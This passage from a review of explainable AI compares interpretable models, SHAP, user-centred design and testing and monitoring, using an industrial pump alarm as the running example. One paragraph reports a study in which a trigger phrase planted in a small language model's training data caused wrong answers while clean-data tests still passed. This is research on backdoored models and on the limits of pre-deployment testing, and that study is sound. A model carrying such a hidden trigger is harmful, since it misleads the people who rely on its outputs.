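The comparisons above cover only tabular data. An engineer can interpret a column called "temperature" but not a single pixel in a weld photograph, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. One option is case-based reasoning, which would label a weld by its resemblance to stored photographs of known defects. An inspector could compare the photographs, but if a neural network measured the resemblance, the inspector could not read that step.

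Developers can also use distillation, which means training a readable model to imitate a black box and then using it instead. Jia and colleagues cite examples for images, speech and text. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the distilled model makes the predictions itself, so any difference from the original affects the accuracy of the predictions, not the faithfulness of their explanation.

Sensor signals fall in between. Engineers can summarize an hour of vibration data in a few columns, such as its average, its peak and its strength at certain frequencies, and fit an additive model to them. This works if the columns preserve the signs of a fault. A neural network trained on the raw signal may detect a pattern nobody thought to measure, and benchmarks that use ready-made tables cannot show how much accuracy that adds.

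Readable models can also handle some text. The New York grid records included free-text repair tickets, and the project still produced models that used a few meaningful inputs. However, a scorecard cannot replace a language model for open-ended work such as summarising a complaint.

### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

A readable model might be worth some lost accuracy if it helped people decide when to follow its predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model.

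The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to see either no model or one of four versions of a price-prediction model. The versions used either two or eight inputs, and their formula was either visible or hidden. On ordinary apartments all four made the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

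People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's figure unchanged.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same pattern.

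In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's figure. Someone who went from $800,000 to $900,000 after a prediction of $1 million would score 0.5. The visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model did not differ significantly on this measure either.

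The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the possible explanation that the formula distracts people from the apartment itself. Half the participants saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the warning, those who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

These results suggest that showing operators a formula won't by itself help them catch errors. But the participants were laypeople using one linear model for one task, and a maintenance engineer may be quicker to notice an odd reading. The experiments also compared a visible formula with no explanation, so they don't show that SHAP would work better.

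Defenders of readable models can reply that the main benefit comes earlier, when experts audit and correct the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments in a similar way, by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A property valuer who noticed this before release could have capped the bathroom term or made it depend on the number of bedrooms. Every later user would then have had better predictions without needing to read the formula. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that it is hard to persuade people to use a model at all, and that interpretability is a key factor in persuading them.

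The reply is plausible, but the four experiments did not test it, because specialists did not review or repair a model in any of them. A readable model does not guarantee a useful audit. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public-policy problems in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. An organisation that accepts lower accuracy so that experts can review its model also needs experts with the time to read it and the authority to change it.

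## Third view: start from the question each user needs answered

A readable formula for the pump alarm would help a validator check the model, but an operator could not tell from it whether to stop the pump. People who take the user-centred view therefore choose between SHAP and an interpretable model only after they know what each person has to decide.

Some software engineers write down the need for an explanation before building anything, just as they do requirements for speed or security. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, quotes a template for this that researchers proposed in 2019. Engineers using the template state who the explanation is for, in what context, and which aspect of which thing it should explain, details that an instruction to "make the model explainable" leaves out. For the pump, a team might write that the operator, during an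 alarm, needs to know how reliable the sensor readings behind the estimate are.

### The questions behind one alarm

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) sorted the questions people ask about AI systems into nine types. The table applies them to the pump from the introduction, whose alarm sounds at 40%. The answers in the last three rows add invented details about the plant.

| Question | Answer for the pump | Source of the answer |
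|---|---|---|
| Why is the risk 60%? | Compared with an ordinary day, temperature adds 30 points and vibration adds 20 | Feature attribution |
| Why is there an alarm today and not yesterday, when the pump was just as hot? | Vibration was normal yesterday, so the risk was 30% | Counterfactual explanation, or an attribution with yesterday as the baseline |
| What if the temperature were normal? | The risk would be 20% | Running the model again with that reading |
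| What would have to change for the alarm to stop? | Either reading would have to return to normal | Counterfactual explanation |
| What could change without stopping the alarm? | Neither reading, because the alarm needs both to be high | A rule that guarantees the output |
| How does the model work in general? | The four percentages for the four combinations of readings | Interpretable model, or a simple approximation of a complex one |
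| How well does it perform? | 12 of the last 40 alarms were false | Records of past alarms |
| What data did it learn from? | Three years of readings from this plant | Documentation |
| What does the output mean? | The chance of a failure within a week | Documentation |

Only the first question can be answered directly with SHAP, and the last three can be answered from good records without an explanation method. Yet an operator deciding whether to believe the alarm might learn more from the 12 false alarms than from the Shapley values.

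"Why not" questions are harder to answer than they seem. Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and related staff at IBM, and several complained that the available tools explained why a model gave an output but not why it didn't give the expected one. One interviewee worked on software for managing sales inventory. LIME might attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Answering such a question requires knowing which alternative the user has in mind, and users often don't say. The pump's operator could be comparing today with yesterday, or this pump with the one beside it, and the two comparisons may have different answers.

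The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 46 of them fell outside the nine types. The researchers set aside 22 of these as too specific to one product. The other 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean, why it uses a particular input and what happened to other users. At the plant, someone might ask whether last month's update made the alarm more sensitive, what the model counts as a failure, or what the night shift did about the same alarm. They could find the answers in a change log or a glossary, or by asking a colleague, but not in an attribution or a counterfactual.

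Explanation methods also can't answer questions about variables a model doesn't use. The pump model uses only temperature and vibration, so no method can derive from it what would happen at a lower flow rate, even if the operator asks. Users may also not know what to do next after getting a correct answer to "why". A designer of supply-chain software told Liao and colleagues that its users want the reason for a predicted delay because it determines what they do. They can do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call.

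### From questions to a design

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the list of questions into a procedure with four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they want to understand about the system, why they want to know it and what a good answer would look like.
2. The team groups similar questions and decides which matter most.
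3. Designers and AI engineers choose a method for each important question. At this point they may also decide to use a simpler model.
4. They build a first version, compare it with what users said they needed, and revise it.

The researchers tried this with a team at a large technology company that was developing a model to predict unplanned hospital admissions and similar events. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions, between three and 12 each. The participant who asked 12 had worked extensively with AI. She first asked why a patient was at risk, then what she could change in the patient's care, and only later about the algorithm and its training data.

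When asked why she wanted to know about the algorithm, she explained that, as the person responsible for the patient, she needed to know the model's limitations so that she could judge when to rely more on her own experience. A short note on the kinds of patient the model tends to misjudge would have been more useful to her than a diagram of the network, though the diagram would have answered her literal question.

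She also asked what had worked for other patients with the same risk profile. Liao and colleagues classed this as a question about how to get a different prediction, for which their guide suggests counterfactuals. But a counterfactual might show that the risk would be lower if the patient had fewer past admissions, which a doctor can't change. To find out what worked, the hospital would need records of treatments and outcomes, and a way to tell whether the treatment caused the improvement. The categories can narrow the choice of method, but the team still has to check that the result answers the question.

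### Who the explanations have served

Early deployments mostly served the people who built the models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. The most common users were machine-learning engineers looking for faults in their own models. In a summary of eight selected deployments, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served loan applicants or anyone else affected by the decisions.

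One reason the interviewees gave was that explanations often disagreed with the judgement of experts in the field, partly because the models had picked up coincidences in the data. They also said that some explanations took too long to compute while a user was waiting, and that others risked revealing private information. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no clear way of deciding what they wanted an explanation for, the problem that a question-based design is supposed to solve.

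These interviews describe practice before 2020, but later studies found much the same gap. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. They concluded that most explanation methods still centred on data scientists evaluating a model, and that people without AI expertise needed more help. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one of the 42 practitioners interviewed reported using explanations in a live system to make it more trustworthy. Another preferred an interpretable model for a regulated application.

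In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten of the 14 had trouble explaining their systems to non-technical people, and seven complained that there was no standard approach. Data scientists might use SHAP or LIME for technical and legal audiences, but they had no standard method for end users. One relied on custom dashboards for different audiences.

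Practitioners are often dissatisfied with explanations even for their own purposes. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on software that processes text. Eleven said the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME. The paper's table lists ten people from industry and five from universities, but its limitations section gives nine and six. Interviewees suggested tailoring explanations to each kind of user. They also wanted faster methods, better-maintained software and agreed ways to evaluate explanations, so their dissatisfaction only partly supports tailoring.

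These samples are small and far from random. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews, and Habiba and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and referrals. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. Studies like these cannot show how common a particular problem is in an industry.

Defenders reply that interviews are meant to discover needs, not to count them. If one operator asks whether somebody has just replaced the vibration sensor, the designers learn of a question they might have missed. Dhaini and colleagues also report that their later interviews produced no new themes. The difficulty of explaining models to non-specialists came up repeatedly in studies with different participants.

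The reply works less well against another weakness, that most of the interviewees build or design AI systems. Liao, Gruen and Miller acknowledge that they learned about users' questions from designers, not users. A data scientist can report that a customer didn't understand a chart, but may not know what the customer needed instead. The hospital project did ask its intended users, but there were only nine of them, so this view still has little evidence from users.

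### What people ask for and what helps them

People can feel that they understand an explanation without being able to use it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 people working in machine learning at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model with its built-in charts, and the other five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers had built six common problems into the task.

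For one of the six problems, the researchers had replaced the real ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, imitating a common way of filling in missing data. The model learned to predict high incomes at 38, and the charts showed a spike there. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One of the other seven wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

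This result is awkward for the user-centred view because the researchers had asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income. The participants had a relevant question and a chart that answered it faithfully, but most missed the problem. They needed to know that somebody had filled in missing ages with the average, which was a fact about the history of the data rather than the model.

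Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to release the model. Across the survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding, which is a point in favour of readable models. However, survey participants could not explore the data, as they could have done at work.

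People also tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because they see no downside. But unnecessary explanations can distract or confuse them. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe this tendency as a "why-not mentality", a term from earlier research. Open-ended questions avoid this problem but make people guess what they might want in a situation they are not in.

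Deters and colleagues propose watching for signs that a user needs an explanation. They asked 66 people about software they had recently used and identified 17 kinds of user behaviour and eight system events that could be such signs. A user who enters one wrong password has probably mistyped it, but a user who enters several may welcome an explanation. A pump monitor could similarly offer more detail when an operator keeps switching between the alarm and the sensor history. The survey covered everyday software, so nobody knows yet whether the same signs would work in a control room. Even if they did, they would show that the operator was looking for something, but not whether the explanation led to a better decision.

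People may also fail to ask for information that would help them. The designers interviewed by Liao and colleagues repeatedly ranked questions about performance near the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI. This was partly because users found accuracy figures hard to interpret and wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a particular task. The record of 12 false alarms in 40 is more useful for judging that than a technical accuracy score. An AI safety expert interviewed by Habiba and colleagues similarly suggested giving users performance measures they can understand instead of explaining the model's inner workings.

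Advocates of the user-centred view can accept most of this. They treat a request as evidence of what someone is trying to do, so designers need not supply exactly what was requested. Their procedure also includes testing the design, preferably with users. That defence holds only if the test measures more than satisfaction, because ratings can be misleading, as participants' 5.6 out of 7 in Kaur's experiment shows. A plant would have to check whether operators with the explanation ignored more false alarms without missing more real faults.

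### Role and expertise

People with the same job title can need different explanations. Two operators on the same shift may both have to decide whether to stop a pump. One has worked there for 20 years and knows that this pump shakes whenever the tank runs low, while the other started last month and doesn't know what a normal vibration reading is. Both may be unfamiliar with Shapley values, because expertise in pumps is separate from expertise in AI.

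The studies contain examples of both kinds. The hospital participant who asked the most questions knew a lot about AI, although she is only one person and the technology company, not the hospital, had provided her. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced data scientists were less likely to be misled by the rearranged charts. Dhaini and colleagues describe the opposite problem of an engineer who understands the explanation method but lacks the medical knowledge to interpret its results for a medical text.

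Designers could use a person's role to decide what an explanation covers and their expertise to decide how much it spells out. Both operators need to know that a fitter replaced the vibration sensor yesterday. The new operator may also need to be told that a badly mounted sensor can give false high readings, and how to check the mounting.

Liao and colleagues found that users' needs also varied with their reason for asking, the kind of data, the stakes and the time available, so starting from each user's question may be too simple. For example, an operator might read two pages about the model while training for the job but want a single line during an alarm.

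### What tailoring costs

Tailored explanations take time to design and maintain. With five roles and nine types of question, the pump monitor could need up to 45 explanations, and the team would have to review them whenever it retrained the model. Designers told Liao, Gruen and Miller that product teams were reluctant to spend this time when they had a release date to meet. Explanations also take up users' time. One designer of a medical tool said that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted.

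Supporters reply that a team needs to answer only the most important questions, and that many answers can serve several roles. The record of false alarms, for example, is useful to the operator, the process engineer and the validator. Finding the questions need not take much work. The nine hospital interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, so they took nine hours at most, although analysing them took longer. A team that cannot reach its users can use the published list of questions instead.

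Saving money by leaving developers to guess would be riskier. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers wrote explanations for end users under a policy that required them to be clear and accessible. The researchers judged almost all of the explanations likely to be incomprehensible to those users. Some developers supplied arrays of pixel values or SHAP charts without labels, and many wrote something closer to internal documentation for other engineers. The researchers made this judgement without relying on end users, but an unlabelled chart is hard to defend as a clear explanation.

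Conversational tools might reduce the work of tailoring explanations by answering questions as they come up. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) explored this approach with 26 healthcare and policy practitioners. For now, tailoring makes most sense where many people need the same answer, such as applicants who want to know why a lender refused them. If a plant has one monitored pump and one experienced operator, posting the engineer's phone number next to the alarm might work just as well.

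## Fourth view: rely on testing and monitoring more than explanation

An operator who phones an experienced engineer about an alarm relies mainly on the engineer's record of being right. Sceptics of explanation would likewise judge the pump monitor mainly by its record.

Proponents of this view often take their examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. A convincing theory can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not.

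Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, apply this reasoning to AI. They want experts in each field to verify and certify a system's performance, so that other people can rely on it as patients rely on a prescription. Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, calls the underlying theory computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if they cannot see how. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that responsible reliance needs institutions that divide up the work of checking. The pump's operator cannot test the model during a shift, so somebody else must do it.

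### The case against requiring explanations

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan 2020) argues that people usually want to interpret a model to achieve some other goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often achieve it in other ways. A lender worried about discrimination can compare its refusals and errors across groups of applicants without looking inside the model. Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Someone who asks a colleague for the reason behind an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired, and a perfectly faithful account of a neural network might be just as unhelpful.

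Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, whatever kind of system makes it. For example, when a bank's software flags a card payment as possible fraud, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase, which the customer can do without knowing why the software flagged it. Robbins also describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human call handlers, and 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins considers the software harmless because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before, but acknowledges the concern that call handlers might start to take the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no cardiac arrest.

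Robbins also describes a catch-22. A person can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, they could write those considerations into ordinary software and would not need machine learning. However, a lender may know that income is an acceptable consideration and race is not, yet still need data to learn how much weight to give income. The additive models recommended in the second view learn such weights, and people can inspect them.

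Rudin objects that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. Afroogh and colleagues extend this objection, arguing that an incomplete explanation leaves its relation to the model unclear, so it needs another explanation, and that one needs another, without end. But an incomplete explanation can still answer a limited question exactly, as a counterfactual does for the pump.

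The worry about unearned confidence is better supported. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In another study they cite, 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure were 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased model with explanations. The explanations evidently did not protect them, but the figure combines the effects of the model and its explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations made matters worse. Researchers seldom test how their explanations affect people, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) shows.

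### What would take an explanation's place

Banks already do some of the following under their model validation rules, and a plant could do the same for its pumps.

The first step is to test the model on later data than it was trained on. The plant has three years of readings, so the developers could train the model on the first two years and test it on the third. Choosing test days at random would make the model look more accurate than it is, because bearings wear out over weeks and the days on either side of a test day would be in the training data. In the test year, the developers would check whether about 60% of the weeks with a 60% estimate ended in a failure. They would need many failures to judge how often the monitor misses one. Even if it caught all of 30 failures, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. One pump will not fail 30 times in a year, so the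 plant would have to pool data from its pumps and assume that they wear out in similar ways.

Next, the plant could run the monitor beside its existing inspection rounds, with the alarm silenced so that nobody acts on it. Suppose that 20 pumps developed faults during a six-month trial:

| | Rounds found the fault in time | Rounds did not |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor found the fault in time | 9 | 7 |
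| Monitor did not | 2 | 2 |

The monitor found 16 faults and the rounds found 11. Replacing the rounds with the monitor would catch five more faults overall but miss two that the inspectors now find, while keeping both would catch 18. The plant would also have to compare false alarms. It should make these comparisons before operators start acting on the alarms, because once they stop a pump at every alarm, nobody learns whether that pump would have kept running.

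Parallel running, which plant engineers sometimes request, may also earn users' trust. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* is an 18-month study of the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians trusted the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they did not need a detailed account of how it worked.

Input alarms warn that the model is meeting conditions unlike its training data. The simplest kind checks one reading at a time. If the training data stop at 80 °C, a reading of 95 °C sets it off. A drift alarm compares many recent readings with the training data, often using the population stability index:

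PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the recent share of readings in category i and qᵢ is the share in the training data. If the pump ran hot on 10% of days in training and on 35% of days last month, the index is 0.25 × ln(3.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.65/0.90), or about 0.39. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, but the cause could be a hot summer that the model handles well. A drift alarm can also miss a change that matters. If the plant switched to bearings that wear out faster, the readings might look the same while failures doubled, and only the failure records would show the change.

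Uncertainty matters because two estimates of 60% can deserve different amounts of confidence. If the pump failed in 12 of 20 similar weeks, the true risk could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which extends below the 40% alarm threshold. With 120 failures in 200 weeks, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

Conformal prediction produces such ranges for almost any model. Suppose another model predicts how many days a pump has left. The developers hold back 99 past cases, record how far off each prediction was, and take the 90th smallest error. If that error is six days, a prediction of 30 days becomes "24 to 36 days". Ranges made this way contain the true figure at least 90% of the time on average, provided new cases resemble the 99.

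That condition often fails. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) trained a model on January's messages from war-reporting channels on Telegram to predict which messages people would forward widely. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the model's stated range of answers would include the right one in 90% of cases. Coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% by May, while confident wrong predictions rose from 2% to 9%. They also built a monitor that used only unlabelled inputs. Letting the system decline to answer when the monitor detected trouble cut errors by 28%.

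In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman gives a reason to prefer stated uncertainty to an attribution. SHAP works from the pump's readings and the model, so its output contains no information about the pump beyond what is in the readings. A perfectly rational operator who had the readings and knew how they related to failures would gain nothing from it. A real operator might, if the attribution drew attention to an overlooked reading. The probability that an alarm is correct, by contrast, is direct information about the pump.

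The plant can then set operating limits, such as one type of pump, one type of bearing and temperatures up to 80 °C. Outside these limits, the screen would show "no estimate" and operators would rely on a fixed vibration limit and daily inspections. The drawback is that people have to keep doing inspections often enough to stay good at them.

### Conditions the tests did not include

Shakhovska and colleagues present their work as proof that tests of predictions are not enough. Their argument compares two models that score each case x as follows:

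s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

The second model, s′, gives weight W to an extra input v. If v is zero in every test case, the two models make identical predictions, so their accuracy, coverage and all other test results are the same. For the pump, v might be 1 when the plant runs on its backup water supply, which it never did in the test year. If W is −50 points, on the first day of backup supply the second model will lower a 60% risk estimate to 10%, and no alarm will sound. In the researchers' constructed example, the two models had identical test results, but their accuracy was 82% and 41% once the extra input became active.

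The researchers also planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model. Coverage on clean test data stayed between 88% and 90%, so the test did not reveal the problem, while the rate at which the phrase caused wrong answers rose from 39% to 99%.

The proof covers tests on sampled data before a system goes into use. An input alarm would detect the first day of backup supply, and Shakhovska and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover detectors that work after deployment. A careful tester could also set v to 1 by hand, although nobody could try every possible trigger phrase. SHAP would not reveal the problem in the test year, because v always equals its baseline of zero and so its Shapley value is zero for every alarm. Reading the formula would reveal the problem at once, so this is a better argument for interpretable models than for SHAP.

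### Right for the wrong reason

A model can also pass its tests by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, had a watermark in the lower left corner. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts how researchers found that a classifier used the watermark to recognise horses and failed when it was removed. Testing on more photographs from the same collection would not have exposed this, because the watermark appeared among those too. Researchers call reliance on such a cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's behaviour.

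The effect also occurs in industrial inspection. Many inspection systems use anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that a detector relying on the wrong features can systematically miss a wide range of manufacturing defects. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) had already traced many such errors to the detectors' structure, which prevented them from finding the relevant features even with vast amounts of data. They suggest combining several types of detector so that their weaknesses cancel out.

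Sceptics can reply that a factory should test for false cues directly, for example by changing the lighting or the camera, but somebody first has to suspect the right cue. In both anomaly-detection studies, the researchers found the cues with explanation tools. This is a strong reason for developers to keep using such tools, but weaker support for showing explanations to users. Afroogh and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose explanations led physicians to over-rely on it, although it was detecting patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of disease.

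A prediction can be accurate on past records but become wrong when people act on it. One model ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Pump records could mislead in the same way. If operators had always stopped pumps that ran hot, few hot pumps would have failed, and the model could have learned that heat is safe. Sceptics answer that an organisation should test a model on the decision it will support. A plant might do this by letting a few spare pumps run hot, but a hospital could not send patients with asthma home as an experiment.

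### Reasons for a single decision

An error rate describes a group of cases, so the pump's record of 12 false alarms in 40 does not show whether this alarm is false, though it may be enough to decide whether to send a fitter. A lender's error rate is almost useless to a refused loan applicant, because it does not identify a record to correct or a debt to reduce. Public bodies may also owe citizens reasons. People accountable for a decision may have their own reason to avoid a black box. A reader commenting on Hullman's post gave the example of a radiologist who will take the blame for a mistake and may reasonably avoid such a system, even if it is more accurate than the average expert.

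An average can also hide poor results for a particular group. Robbins defends opaque software that identifies cancerous moles, partly because dermatologists cannot fully put their own judgement into words, but notes that it performs poorly on dark skin. The remedy is to test more and report results separately for each skin tone, because an explanation of one diagnosis would not reveal the pattern.

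Supporters of this view make substantial concessions. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, according to Pedeferri's summary (2021). Afroogh and colleagues would use simple, readable models where these perform adequately, and keep SHAP and LIME as tools for developers. In medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation.

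Testing meets the validator's needs well and gives the operator much of what they need to deal with an alarm. It helps the process engineer less, because it can show that alarms have doubled but not which maintenance interval to change. It gives the affected person no reasons for a decision. To address this, Robbins would keep machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation. This rule is stricter than Rudin's, which allows readable models learned from data. Under Robbins's rule, a bank could use an opaque model to flag suspicious card payments, but any decision to refuse a loan would have to follow rules written by people.

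## Factories and smart infrastructure: explanations that support the next action

From a good test record, people at a plant can judge how far to trust an alarm, but they still have to decide what to do about the pump. In the pump example, high temperature added 30 points to the estimated risk of failure and high vibration added 20. A fitter cannot repair 30 points. At least five different problems could produce the same two readings:

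| Possible cause | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | Take a detailed vibration measurement at the bearing | Replace the bearing |
| Too little oil | Look at the oil level | Add oil and find the leak |
| Outlet valve nearly closed | Compare the flow with its usual level | Open the valve |
| Motor and pump out of line | Measure the alignment, especially after recent work | Realign them |
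| Loose vibration sensor on a hot day | Take a reading with a handheld instrument | Remount the sensor |

The model uses only the two readings, which are the same in every row, so the estimate and the Shapley values are the same too. Choosing a repair requires information that the model does not use, such as the flow rate, the oil level or the maintenance log. How much of it someone can gather depends on their job.

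### One alarm in three jobs

The control-room operator has only minutes to act. If there is a standby pump, the operator can switch to it before anyone knows the cause. Otherwise, the most useful checks are those the operator can make from the control room. The control system already records the flow rate, so a line beside the alarm reading "flow is half its usual level, check the outlet valve" could save the pump.

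The maintenance planner has days to act. The 60% estimate is the chance of a failure within a week, and a new bearing takes four days to arrive. Suppose two pumps have that estimate, but one has a 10% chance of failing in the first four days and the other has a 50% chance. The planner might let the first pump run until the bearing arrives but would need to arrange a substitute for the second. The two pumps could have identical Shapley values, so the planner needs to see the risk for each day. The planner also needs a likely cause to know which part to order.

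The process engineer has weeks to look for the root cause of recurring alarms. Of the last 40 alarms, 28 were genuine. Suppose 20 of those 28 came when the supply tank was low, although the tank is low only a tenth of the time. That is a strong lead, and it comes from the plant's records, not from the model. To test it, the engineer could keep the tank fuller for three months and count the alarms.

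*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) also compares plant jobs by time pressure and expertise. Five of the six authors worked for ABB, which makes industrial control systems. In their account, process engineers have strong theoretical training and time to use it, while operators must respond quickly and rely on experience of one plant. The paper also says that existing automation handles most tasks while production is stable but offers little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets.

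Kotriwala and colleagues expect operators to abandon AI models that come without explanations, because operators have sometimes switched off automatic controllers they no longer trusted. They drew on their own industrial projects and presented these claims as theses that still needed testing.

### Operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill

EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, showed AI explanations to operators. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports evaluations at two sites. At a copper operation, the model forecast copper recovery from flotation, a process that uses bubbles to separate copper minerals from ground ore. At a pulp mill, where a digester cooks wood chips, the model forecast the Kappa number, a measure of pulp quality that reflects how much of the lignin binding the wood fibres remains.

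After field visits to learn how operators worked, the team trained a neural network for each site on the plant's past data. It also built a dashboard with four views:

- a graph of the forecast alongside sensor data
- a display of how precise past forecasts had been
- a matrix showing the importance of each sensor to the forecast
- the history of any sensor the operator selected, with the moments the model had weighted most

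Eight operators tried the dashboard for flotation and six tried it for the digester. They used a separate system in another room because interfering with the live process could have been dangerous. The evaluations could therefore show whether operators understood the dashboard, but not whether it helped them recover more copper or make better pulp.

Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance, but it gave them a place to start by leading them to open the most important sensors first. Those who knew less about AI commonly took "important" to mean that a sensor's variable would cause the forecast value to change. At the pulp mill, they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. This is statistically normal, just as a pump's current temperature is a good guide to its temperature in five minutes, but operators cannot act on it. At the copper operation,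 the matrix included inputs that operators do not work with, such as the day of the month.

Even after browsing the sensor histories, operators found it hard to tell why a sensor had received its score. They were used to reasoning about causes, and about several variables at once. In their own control systems, they plot several sensors on one graph and look for familiar patterns, but on the prototype they had to find a sensor, memorise its value and scroll to the next. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough. The evidence supports that conclusion for this dashboard, but some of the trouble came from its layout, and the same scores might have been more useful in a better display.

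Some operators also misunderstood the precision display, reading its ranges as the limits within which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Even after the researchers corrected them, operators generally did not use the display to judge the forecast. This is a problem for sceptics of explanation, who would give operators a statement of uncertainty instead.

Most participants also believed that the model adjusted its important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could change the process directly, such as by adding chemicals. This was a reasonable guess in plants full of automatic controllers, but it could be dangerous because an operator who thinks the software is correcting a problem may wait instead of acting.

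Zhang and colleagues write that operators can better assess a forecast when the explanation features variables they consider essential, even if the model relied on others. This suggestion needs caution because such an explanation would be more familiar to operators but less faithful to the model. If the pump model had started to rely on a faulty sensor, an explanation restricted to the variables operators expect to see would hide the fault.

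### Different results at a power plant

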